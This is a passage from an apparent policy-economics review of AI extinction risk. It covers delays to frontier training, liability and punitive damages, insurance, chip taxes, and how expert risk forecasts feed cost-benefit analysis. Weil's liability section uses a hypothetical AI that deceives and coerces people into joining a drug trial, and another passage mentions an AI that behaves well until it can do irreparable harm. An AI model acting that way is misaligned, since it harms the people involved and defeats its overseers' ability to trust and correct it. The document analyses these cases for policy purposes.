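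Amodei's essay also proposes a rule that would slow progress more. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence.

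| Measure | Lifland's median estimates | Gould and Bostock's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days later | |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research: 2 weeks later; of nearly all white-collar work: 4 weeks later | Superintelligence: 37 days later |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months later; of nearly all white-collar work: 3.5–5 months later | Superintelligence: 126 days later (60-day wait) |

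The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to each new model, but Gould and Bostock find that they still fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. Researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

Two or three days might still be worth having. Suppose safety research removes 10 per cent of the remaining danger each year, the rate in many of Bostrom's examples. In two and a half days it removes about 0.07 per cent. A delay costing $100 billion is then worthwhile if the risk of extinction is above about 4 per cent, and one costing $1 billion is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.04 per cent. These figures treat the delay purely as extra time for research. Anthropic also intends to use the six weeks to protect and align a particular model. If that work prevents a theft or a serious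 fault, its value depends little on when dangerous capabilities arrive.

Amodei objects to thinking of AI as "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. Break-even analysis fits that view quite well, since it needs only the change in risk that a decision causes. But someone still has to estimate that change, and Amodei's essay gives no figure to compare with the break-even threshold.

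### Are the costs of delay small?

The economist Justin Wolfers argued in September 2026 that the sums invested in AI are small beside the stakes, and the figures in the example support this. By Lashkari's estimate, all investment in AI came to about 1 per cent of American GDP in 2025, or roughly $310 billion, which is less than a ten-thousandth of $3.4 quadrillion. Even if a delay destroyed the value of a whole year's investment, it would break even by cutting the risk of extinction by 9 in 100,000.

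However, the amount invested is a poor measure of the cost of a delay, because people would also wait longer for whatever the investment was going to produce, and that could be worth far more. Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The essay still argues for slowing down, so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

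Suppose that AI will eventually add 10 per cent to American output, or $3.1 trillion a year. A one-year delay would then cost $3.1 trillion, and would have to cut the risk by about 0.09 percentage points to break even. If a year of research removes a tenth of the risk, waiting is worthwhile when the risk is above roughly 0.9 per cent. The threshold would be higher if earlier AI also prevented many deaths, as in Bostrom's timing model, and lower if society could adopt the safest uses first, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

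The same 0.9 per cent applies to any short delay, since a delay a hundredth as long postpones a hundredth of the benefit and allows a hundredth of the research. The AI Futures Project's estimate of two to three days therefore implies that both the safety gained from extra time and the growth lost are small, but not that the growth lost from Anthropic's delay outweighs the safety gained.

Some delays may be unnecessary because laboratories can find resources for safety research in other ways. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan models a laboratory that can take computing power for safety research either from its customers or from the research that makes its models more capable. If it takes the computing power from customers and uses most of it early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 25 to 14 per cent, with no delay to new capabilities. If the chance starts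 at 75 per cent, it falls to 51. Allowing the laboratory to cut capability research as well improves these results by less than one percentage point. Customers do lose some service, and Gan too assumes how much danger the extra research would remove, but the result suggests that more safety work need not require a delay.

### If a rival gets there first

The strongest reason to doubt the value of a delay by one company is that its competitors may keep going. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" for this reason. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead over Chinese models.

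A slightly higher chance that a less careful developer builds the decisive system first can outweigh the whole benefit in the example. If the delay raises that chance by 1 percentage point, and this developer's system is 1 percentage point more likely to kill everyone, the delay adds 1 in 10,000 to the risk. That is more than three times the reduction needed to justify spending $100 billion. But if competitors follow Anthropic's example and take more care, the delay could reduce the risk by more than Anthropic's own safety work does. Amodei believes that companies copy one another's safety practices, partly because they compete for staff who care about those practices.

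Amodei supports slowing down but opposes a general pause, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and the benefits are too great to give up. Lifland agrees that the United States should not simply let China win, but draws a different conclusion. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. It therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume research, as slowly as they could without losing to China. The cost of a long pause would be enormous, but if China joined, the United States would not give up its lead by pausing.

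## Making developers pay for the risk: liability, insurance and taxes

A company that delays a dangerous model loses revenue, while other people get almost all of the safety benefit. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives an extreme example in the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), in which a system has a 1-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50 per cent chance of earning its developer $100 billion. The company's expected gain is about $50 billion. If each of the world's 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, the expected cost of the deaths is $80 billion.

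In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes using the courts to make developers pay for such risks. Developers would then have to weigh the danger to everyone else as well as their own profits.

### Why ordinary lawsuits fall short

Tort law lets people sue for harms other than breach of contract, such as an injury in a car crash. The usual remedy is compensatory damages, a sum meant to leave the victim as well off as before. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

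This fails for the worst disasters. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and a smaller catastrophe might still destroy the courts. Even if the courts survived, the company might be unable to pay. Weil told Filan that insurance policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion, which is enough for 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. Courts usually award somewhat less than $10 million per death, because they leave out what the victim's life was worth to the victim. Once the damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, it pays nothing more for further deaths.

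Victims of smaller accidents normally have to show negligence, which means pointing to a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. That is hard when nobody knows how to make the system safe, and courts don't count not building it as a precaution. Weil would therefore apply strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful. American law already applies strict liability to some unusually dangerous activities, including blasting with dynamite.

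### Charging for a disaster that did not happen

Strict liability still doesn't work for catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for. Weil proposes addressing these with punitive damages, which courts can add to ordinary compensation. A company whose AI caused a small accident would also pay for having risked a larger disaster.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, equivalent to 100,000 deaths at $10 million each. The expected loss is

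0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

Not every accident says much about catastrophic risk. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for one victim's share:

punitive damages = N × (victim's harm / expected payable harm) × relative elasticity

N is the expected loss from disasters too large to pay for. Expected payable harm is the total harm the developer should have expected from smaller accidents. The last term measures how much preventing this kind of accident would also reduce the risk of those disasters, compared with preventing the average accident. Suppose half the payable harm comes from deception and half from ordinary software faults unrelated to catastrophe. The term is then 2 for victims of deception and 0 for everyone else, so victims of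 deception receive all the punitive damages.

The next table applies the formula to the clinical trial, using a 1-in-a-million risk of extinction, 8 billion lives and a VSL of $10 million. Every row except the last assumes that the trial was certain to go wrong.

| Change from the baseline | Total punitive damages | For each of 100 participants |
|---|---|---|
| None | $80 billion | $800 million |
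| Extinction risk of 1 in 10 million | $8 billion | $80 million |
| Extinction risk of 1 per cent | $800 trillion | $8 trillion |
| Only the 340 million Americans count | $3.4 billion | $34 million |
| Each life worth $5 million | $40 billion | $400 million |
| As many future people count as are alive now | $160 billion | $1.6 billion |
| The trial had a 1-in-10 chance of going wrong | $800 billion | $8 billion |

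The last row follows from the purpose of the scheme. If the accident happens only one time in ten, the company must pay ten times as much when it does, or it will pay too little on average. Weil's clinical trial example leaves out this step. Weil also suggests that the payable harm can be estimated simply by adding up the harm the system has done, which would undercharge every developer whose accident was not certain to happen.

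### What a jury would have to know

The probability is the hardest input to establish. Weil proposes that experts list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe and test each one. For example, if there is a 1 per cent chance that the system could build a biological weapon and a 1-in-10,000 chance that it would do so if it could, the risk from that route is 1 in a million. Adding up the risks from each route gives a minimum, since the experts may have missed some routes.

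But tests can't easily measure such small probabilities. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a failure is rarer than 1 in a million, using repeated trials alone, takes about 3 million trials without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble the conditions in which a catastrophe might happen.

The jury must also judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it at the time of deployment. Weil says the accident may help experts decide which dangers to examine, but should not change their estimate of the probability. Elsewhere, Weil counts the jury's knowledge of the accident as an advantage over regulators, who must act before an accident happens. The two positions are compatible only if the accident reveals something the company already knew or should have known.

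Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends, at least implicitly, on an estimate of how large the risk is. That is true, but a rough estimate is often enough for a break-even test, while a damages award has to be calculated from a specific one. If experts' estimates of the probability differ tenfold, the damages based on them will too.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a similar scheme earlier. He would limit the jury's discretion with a checklist of dangerous features and a fixed formula that raises damages for each one present. Weil thinks the formula's weights are arbitrary and that many features are matters of degree, but would welcome a simpler formula if someone could find one that tracked the risk.

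Weil is less worried about unpredictable juries, because companies respond to the award they expect. If some juries award too much and others too little, the errors may cancel out. But bankruptcy limits what a company pays only when the award is high. Suppose the right award is $80 billion and juries are equally likely to choose $20 billion or $140 billion. A company that can pay at most $100 billion would pay $60 billion on average, which is too little even though the juries are right on average.

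### Companies that cannot pay, and accidents that never come

Punitive damages can themselves exceed what a company can pay. A company with $10 billion available can cover the damages for an extinction risk of at most 1 in 8 million. With $1 trillion, which Weil uses as the limit of what is insurable, it can cover a risk of at most 1 in 80,000. Weil acknowledges the problem for very large risks, such as a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, but on these figures it begins at far smaller risks. A developer facing ruin after any accident has a strong reason not to deploy the system. If it deploys anyway, cutting the extinction risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent does not reduce what it would pay after an accident.

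The scheme also depends on an accident small enough that the courts still work and the defendant is still solvent. Weil concedes that it will deter too little if developers expect few of these "warning shots", for instance because an AI might behave well until it could do irreparable harm. But Weil argues that the threat of damages can work even if no company ever pays them, provided developers think such an accident is likely enough. Legislatures could help by announcing the rules before the first case.

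Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger danger. Under Weil's formula they gain little by doing this, because the award rises as accidents become rarer. That protection disappears if the award exceeds what the company can pay or if the company can eliminate the small accidents altogether.

Existing law is another obstacle. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and the US Constitution's guarantee of due process limits how far they can exceed compensation. In the clinical trial they are 200 times compensation. Weil doubts that courts will change the rules, since they have not followed the legal economists Polinsky and Shavell's older arguments for using punitive damages purely as a deterrent. A state legislature could drop the malice requirement, and a statute would give companies fair warning, which might ease some of the constitutional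 concern. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that accidents closely related to extinction risk may be hard to find, and that the resulting signal to developers would be too noisy to make them much more careful.

The scheme would miss some harm even if juries were perfect. Weil gives the example of Meta releasing a model that helps Chinese companies catch up, which leads OpenAI to rush out something dangerous. No court would hold Meta responsible for the resulting harm.

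Making developers pay for the whole risk could also stop worthwhile projects, because developers don't collect the whole benefit. If a system is worth $200 billion to the world but earns its developer only $50 billion, an $80 billion charge for its expected harm will stop it, even though the benefits exceed the harm. This matters for Jones's and Bostrom's models, in which most of the gain is growth or longer life for everyone. Weil would subsidise the useful kinds of AI, so that developers still pay for the risk.

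### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for systems that have more dangerous capabilities. A regulator would set the amount, and a developer could deploy the system only if it could afford the policy or raise enough capital to cover itself. An insurer has its own money at stake and may be more cautious than the developer, which helps most when the company's executives don't believe in the danger.

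Insurance alone does not solve the problem of extinction. If a policy pays at most $10 billion, a 1-in-a-million chance of the maximum claim adds only $10,000 to a fair premium. A chance of extinction adds nothing, because nobody would be left to make a claim. The premium reflects the danger to humanity only if the policy also covers Weil's punitive damages. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on Californian AI policy, argues more generally that insurance probably won't work without liability.

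Insurers also prefer losses that happen independently, so that premiums from the many customers without a claim can pay the few who have one. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists independence as one of six conditions for insurability. An AI fault could harm the customers of thousands of companies on the same day. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes insurers as already pulling back from AI.

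*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) acknowledges that commercial insurers can't cover existential risk, but argues that measures against smaller catastrophes would also reduce existential risk where the two risks are correlated. Weil's proposal for punitive damages depends on the same correlation. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* instead proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge premiums based on risk, which it could collect before any accident. For extinction, such a premium is really a tax, because the government could never pay out either.

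Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear plant operators buy insurance up to a limit and the public bears most of the risk beyond it. Weil rejects this model for AI because developers most need a reason to prevent the largest disasters. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so they can rely on safety rules instead of liability, but no such rules exist for very capable AI.

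### A tax on chips

Jones's question about taxing AI chips was mainly about how to pay for safety work. A tax works well for this because it raises money immediately, without a jury verdict, including from companies that might later go bankrupt.

A tax on AI chips is a poor way to reward caution. Weil points out that a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, while two AI systems of the same size can carry very different risks. Under a 10 per cent tax, two companies that each buy $10 billion of chips both pay $1 billion, even if one uses half its chips for safety research and the other uses none. The tax also makes safety research more expensive, unless the government gives a rebate for it. Weil would rather tax "misalignment", but if officials could measure that before deployment, they could simply ban the dangerous systems.

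### What lawmakers have taken up

Legislators have shown more interest in strict liability than in charging developers for disasters that did not happen. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025) would have made developers strictly liable for injuries to people who weren't using their models, but a committee held it for further study, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 5224*. A later bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), would give developers a complete defence if the AI met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) still opposed it, arguing that the original developer has little knowledge of, or control over, how others use a model. A similar New York bill, covering models that cost over $100 million to train, was in committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50.

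The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would impose strict liability once an AI has killed at least 100 people, injured 500, disrupted critical infrastructure or destroyed over $1 billion of property. The bill includes no punitive damages for unrealised risk and no duty to insure. It would not cover Weil's clinical trial, with 100 people injured.

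Illinois's SB 3444 would instead shield developers from liability when their models kill or seriously injure 100 or more people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, unless the developers acted intentionally or recklessly. Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Weil, who has worked with lawmakers on bills in New York and Rhode Island, called the Illinois bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Legal experts thought the bill was unlikely to pass.

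The Trump administration has favoured existing liability law over new safety rules. There are few precedents for deciding whether the developer or the user should pay when an AI agent causes harm, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Two proposals from October 2026 would partly settle who is liable. A Senate bill would make developers and operators liable for hacking by their agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*), and a House draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

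### Who gets the money

Money can compensate people for a risk of extinction only before the event. At $10 million per life, compensating each person for a 1-in-a-million risk would take $10, or $80 billion for all 8 billion people. None of these schemes would make that payment, and even if one did, it might still be wrong to impose the risk. Under Weil's scheme, the 100 people in the clinical trial would receive $800 million each and everyone else would receive nothing. That may deter the developer, but it doesn't compensate most of the people the developer endangered.

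Payment to a government compensates the people at risk only if they benefit from the money. An American chip tax could pay for lower taxes or better hospitals in the United States, but about 96 per cent of the people at risk live elsewhere. Weil considers sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, which could benefit people in every country. If $80 billion of safety work lowered a later risk of extinction by 1 in a million, the benefit to the people then alive would roughly offset the risk they had borne.

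## Which assumptions drive the results

The main calculations ask different questions, so their answers can conflict without any of them being wrong.

| Calculation | Question | Unit | Probability of disaster | Value of life | Benefit of AI | Future people | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posner's collider | Should it keep running? | Dollars | 1 in 10 million a year | $50,000 | None (research worth $250 million a year) | Counted by doubling the population | No, by $100 million |
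| Jones, growth model | What risk is worth taking for faster growth? | Utility | Solved for | A year is worth 6 years of consumption | 10% growth, perhaps half the deaths | Counted, discounted | 4.9%, or 29% if deaths halve (gamma of 2) |
| Growiec and Prettner | What risk is worth taking in an AI takeover? | Utility | Solved for | A year is worth 11 years of consumption (gamma of 1) or 430 (1.5) | 30% growth | Counted, discounted | 45% (gamma of 1) or 0.28% (1.5) |
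| Shulman and Thornley | Should the US spend $400 billion on prevention? | Dollars | 1.85% a decade, cut by 0.1 points | $7 million | Left out | Left out | Yes, benefits are 1.6 times costs |
| Jones, spending model | What share of GDP should go to safety? | Utility | 1% within ten years | $10 million | Left out | Left out | 15.8% as published, nothing with the units corrected |
| *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* | When should superintelligence launch? | Years of life | Solved for | Not priced | 1,400 years of life | Left out | Now or never: up to 97% risk, or 44% with discounting |
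| Break-even test | What cut in risk repays $10 billion? | Dollars | Not needed | $10 million | Left out | Left out | 3 in a million |
| Weil's damages | What should a developer pay after a small accident? | Dollars | 1 in a million | $10 million | Left out | Left out | $80 billion |

Acemoglu and Lensman, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner, ask how fast to go, and their models give a direction more than a number.

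The growth and timing models calculate the highest risk worth taking, which the reader must compare with an estimate of the actual risk. The spending calculations take the probability of disaster as an input. The benefit is roughly that probability, times the share of it that the spending removes, times the value of the lives at stake. Overestimating any of these tenfold makes the estimated benefit ten times too high.

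Counting people who are not yet born changes the results most. It cut Matheny's cost per life-year from $150,000 to $2.50, a factor of 60,000. The probability of catastrophe has the next largest effect, followed by the effectiveness of safety spending, for which Jones's two assumptions differ by a factor of 27. Jones's results also depend on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Assuming a faster fall lowers the largest existential risk worth accepting for 10 per cent growth from 35 per cent to 2 per cent, but this rises back to 27 per cent if AI also halves the death rate. The official values of a statistical life (VSL) matter much less, since the highest in use is only about twice the lowest.

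### Expert estimates of the probability

The best-known estimates are the medians of 5 and 10 per cent from the survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones and Leigh cite. The 5 per cent came from people asked about AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in any way, and the 10 per cent from people asked only about this happening through a failure to control AI. The second outcome is included in the first, so it can't be more likely. The gap therefore suggests that the wording, or chance differences between the groups, can double the estimate.

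The mean answers were higher, between 14 and 19 per cent, because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. Those figures affect any expected value that gives each expert equal weight, because it uses the mean. If nine people put a risk at 0.1 per cent and one puts it at 30 per cent, the median is 0.1 per cent and the mean is 3.1 per cent. Other ways of pooling forecasts give outliers less weight, and nobody has shown which is best for a risk of this kind. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey was run again in 2024, with results still to come.

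Other groups give much lower numbers. In 2022 the organisation that became the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were subject experts and "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate prediction. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, turns the results into dollars using Shulman and Thornley's method. It estimates what the US government should pay to cut each risk by a hundredth of itself, at $7 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate. The author uses the superforecasters' figures for AI and warns that the workings are unchecked, though the AI values do follow from the stated inputs. Scaling them up to the experts' forecasts gives the last column:

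| AI extinction by | Superforecasters' risk | Value of removing a hundredth of it | Experts' risk | Value of removing a hundredth of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | $0.02 billion | 0.02% | $4 billion |
| 2050 | 0.03% | $3.4 billion | 1.1% | $125 billion |
| 2100 | 0.38% | $10.5 billion | 3% | $83 billion |

The experts' figure is lower for 2100 than for 2050 because the post treats all the deaths as happening at the end of the period, and 78 years of discounting removes nine-tenths of their value.

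Individual participants' estimates differed far more than the group medians did. Among participants who gave an answer above zero, 5 per cent put the risk by 2100 below about 1 in a million and another 5 per cent put it above 37 per cent. Removing a hundredth of the risk is worth about $3 million to the United States at the lower figure and about $1 trillion at the higher one.

Whether Jones's model justifies any spending depends on whose estimate is used. With the units corrected, the baseline justifies spending only if the risk over the coming decade is above about 2.4 per cent. If all the risk fell within that decade, the experts' estimate of 3 per cent would justify spending between 2 and 3 per cent of GDP a year, while the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent would justify no spending.

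Past accuracy does not show which group to believe. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored both groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall. Those questions looked at most three years ahead, so even if one group had been clearly more accurate, it might not have been better at forecasting 2100. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on another project, which picked 22 people because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent.

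Growiec and Prettner warn of another problem with public forecasting sites, which is that forecasters can safely predict survival, since their scores won't matter to anyone if they are wrong. They report that in March 2026 the average forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus was a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI responsible for about 3 percentage points of that.

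The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey conducted in May and June 2026. It covers AI catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and has no figure for extinction. The median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and remains an assistant to human workers, and at 10 per cent if AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work by 2030.

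The danger is therefore highest where the benefits would also be largest. Jones makes this point too, but most users of these models combine one estimate of the risk with a separate estimate of the gain. Someone who thinks slower and faster AI progress equally likely might compare an average risk of 6 per cent with an average gain, when the actual gamble will be either a 2 per cent risk for modest gains or a 10 per cent risk for enormous ones. Two people can also agree on the total risk but disagree about the gamble, because a low chance of a very dangerous AI brings much less growth than a high chance of a fairly safe one.

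In one kind of calculation, the probability of extinction almost cancels out. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) estimates the benefit of halving all human-made extinction risk for the next 100 years, with no discounting. Humanity gains between 35 and 49 expected years, whether the yearly risk is 0.07 per cent or 1.5 per cent. Halving a yearly risk of R for a century raises the chance of survival by about 50 × R. But the risk then returns to R forever, so a surviving humanity can expect only 1/R more years, and the product is about 50 years whatever R is. The paper also gives two incompatible dollar totals for this benefit, one nearly three times the other, so the years are more informative. The probability does not cancel out in Matheny's asteroid estimate, because it assumes a future of 1.6 million years if humanity survives the century.

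### When nobody can defend a probability

Someone who finds all these estimates worthless might still want a rule for deciding. Weitzman (2009) showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can fail completely in that case, because willingness to pay for protection has no upper limit.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a disaster cuts consumption to a tenth of today's, a 0.1 per cent chance that it cuts it to a hundredth, a 0.01 per cent chance of a thousandth, and so on without end. With gamma at 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone living on a tenth of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much to someone living on a hundredth. The expected value of one dollar kept safe for the disaster, measured in today's dollars, is

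1% × 100 + 0.1% × 10,000 + 0.01% × 1,000,000 + … = 1 + 10 + 100 + …

Expected harm grows without limit as worse outcomes are included, because their probabilities fall more slowly than the harm rises. Economists call such a distribution fat-tailed. Weitzman argued that people arrive at a fat-tailed distribution when they have to judge extreme outcomes from a limited record, as they do with the climate and even more so with AI.

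William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under special conditions, including a utility function in which the value of a dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend a large part of its income to deflect an asteroid, however unlikely the impact, and no society behaves like that. Robert Pindyck showed in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that capping the value of a dollar makes willingness to pay finite. Willingness to pay can then be higher for a thin-tailed risk than for a fat-tailed one, so the shape of the tail does not determine how much to spend.

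Most of the AI calculations already cap the possible loss. They give death a utility of zero, so the most that people can lose through extinction is the value of their lives. The expected loss becomes infinite, as in Weitzman's argument, only if AI could bring something much worse than death or if the number of future people has no limit. Weitzman also considered capping the loss, using something like a VSL for civilisation as a whole, and found that the answer then depended heavily on the cap. An analyst who allows unlimited losses from AI should also allow them from delaying it, since a world without advanced AI might fail to stop some other disaster.

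Another response is to ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. *Maximin* (2020), by the law professor Cass Sunstein, argues that this is usually a terrible rule for regulators because it would have them give up large and likely benefits to avoid remote harms. Sunstein sees a case for eliminating the worst outcome when it is fairly likely, or so bad that expected value favours eliminating it anyway. The rule adds something to expected-value analysis when the tails are fat or when nobody can assign probabilities. Even then, Sunstein is wary of applying it if avoiding the worst case would be very expensive or would rule out a "miracle", meaning an extraordinary benefit whose probability is just as uncertain.

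AI may offer that kind of benefit. In Bostrom's model, the worst result of launching is immediate death, and the worst result of never launching is the 40 years of life that people can already expect. A planner following maximin would therefore never launch, even if that meant giving up another 1,360 years of life per person to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk of death. Sunstein's reservations hardly apply to safety research, because a $10 billion programme costs each American only about $29. But maximin would equally support every other programme with some chance of preventing extinction, and it gives no reason to stop at any particular budget.

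### A price from small, separate risks

The VSL is estimated from people who face small risks individually, while an AI catastrophe could threaten everyone at once. One problem is that multiplying by the VSL overstates what people could pay to reduce large shared risks. At $10 million each, the lives of all Americans come to about 110 years of GDP. Cutting everyone's risk of death by 1 in 10,000 would be worth about 1 per cent of GDP, which the country could pay, but cutting it by 10 percentage points would be worth 11 years of GDP. One worker can borrow against future wages to escape a large danger, but the whole world has nobody to borrow from.

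Other considerations raise the price, including Shulman and Thornley's point about heirs. Growiec and Prettner add an argument from evolution. A family line can survive a high rate of separate deaths if its members have enough children. But if the whole line has a 10 per cent chance of dying at once in each generation, it has about a 0.5 per cent chance of lasting 50 generations, however many children its members have. Natural selection should therefore have made people more averse to shared risks than to separate ones of the same size.

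Growiec and Prettner suggest that a higher discount rate can represent this extra aversion. But in their model, a higher discount rate lowers what people would pay for safety, so people who feared extinction more would spend less to prevent it. Growiec and Prettner also note that political leaders or the heads of AI companies may make the decision for everyone, and that these people seem unusually willing to take existential risks.

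None of the calculations in the table uses a survey of what people would pay to reduce the risk from AI, or the risk of extinction from any cause. The authors all take their prices from elsewhere, mostly from road safety, workplaces and pollution. An experiment on private risk suggests how badly such prices might transfer. Blasco and Chichilnisky (2018), in *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks*, analyse a study in which people imagined a billion identical pills, one of them deadly, and a payment of $220,000 for swallowing one. About half refused. Taken literally, someone who refuses values their life at more than

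$220,000 / (1 in a billion) = $220 trillion

Strong risk aversion could explain some of these refusals, but it can't explain why others said they would refuse at any odds. Under the standard theory, everyone should accept once the pile of pills is large enough. Blasco and Chichilnisky propose adding a second term to expected utility, which gives the worst outcome a fixed weight however unlikely it is. In their example, with a life worth $3 million, a weight of just over 7 per cent makes a person refuse at any odds.

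Driving to the shops is more dangerous than taking the pill, so people who felt this way in daily life would never do it. Many people may refuse the pill because they dislike the bargain or distrust whoever offers it. If so, their refusals are poor evidence of how much money they would require to accept the risk, but they suggest that people asked to accept a small risk of extinction for money might also reject the question.

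### Several catastrophes at once

Most of these calculations cover AI alone or a single package of measures. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2015) shows that this can mislead when the projects are large, because it may be wrong to carry out all of them even if each passes a cost-benefit test on its own.

Suppose two disasters each threaten to reduce consumption, and people would give up half their consumption to remove either one. Removing either costs 40 per cent of consumption, so each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. With gamma at 2, giving up half of consumption halves welfare, so removing the first threat must double welfare, from 1 to 2 on some scale. Removing the second adds the same amount, from 2 to 3, which is an increase of only a half. People would then give up a third of their consumption for it, less than the 40 per cent it costs. Society should therefore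 remove only one threat, because the projects' benefits add up while their costs compound.

Spending on AI risk leaves less for preventing other catastrophes. This effect disappears for small projects such as Shulman and Thornley's programme, which would cost only about 0.1 per cent of GDP a year. But the sacrifices of 80 per cent or more in Growiec and Prettner's results would leave little for preventing pandemics or nuclear war.

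Someone saved from an AI catastrophe may still die in a nuclear war, so other risks lower the value of preventing an AI catastrophe, and removing any one risk raises the value of removing the rest. Jones mentions this effect and expects it to be minor if the other risks are small. With Shulman and Thornley's figures of 3 per cent for pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war, the value of preventing an AI catastrophe falls by about 8 per cent.

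### Disasters that leave survivors

In Jones's growth model, the only risk that matters is each person's own chance of dying, so the model can also be applied to AI disasters that kill only part of the population. The 4.9 per cent cut-off for extinction then becomes 49 per cent for a disaster that kills a tenth of the population, a risk few people would be comfortable taking.

The 2026 forecasts show how much depends on the death toll. In the rapid-progress scenario, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity at 10 per cent. Each person's risk of dying is then between 1 per cent, if just over a tenth of people die, and 10 per cent, if everyone does. Jones's 4.9 per cent falls inside that range, so the forecast is not enough to determine whether the gamble is worth taking.

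Forecasters think smaller disasters are much more likely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be 85 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a lower threshold, an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance of one by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70 per cent. Both groups thought that if such an event happens, it has a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031, which implies an overall chance of roughly one in six by then. The risks in the first study surely overlap, but the two panels' estimates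 still seem far apart.

Neither set of forecasts is easy to use in a cost-benefit calculation, because each definition covers losses of very different sizes. At $10 million per life, a million deaths are a loss of $10 trillion, 100 times the $100 billion financial loss that would also qualify. Preventing a 10 per cent chance of the deaths is worth $1 trillion, while preventing the same chance of the financial loss is worth $10 billion.

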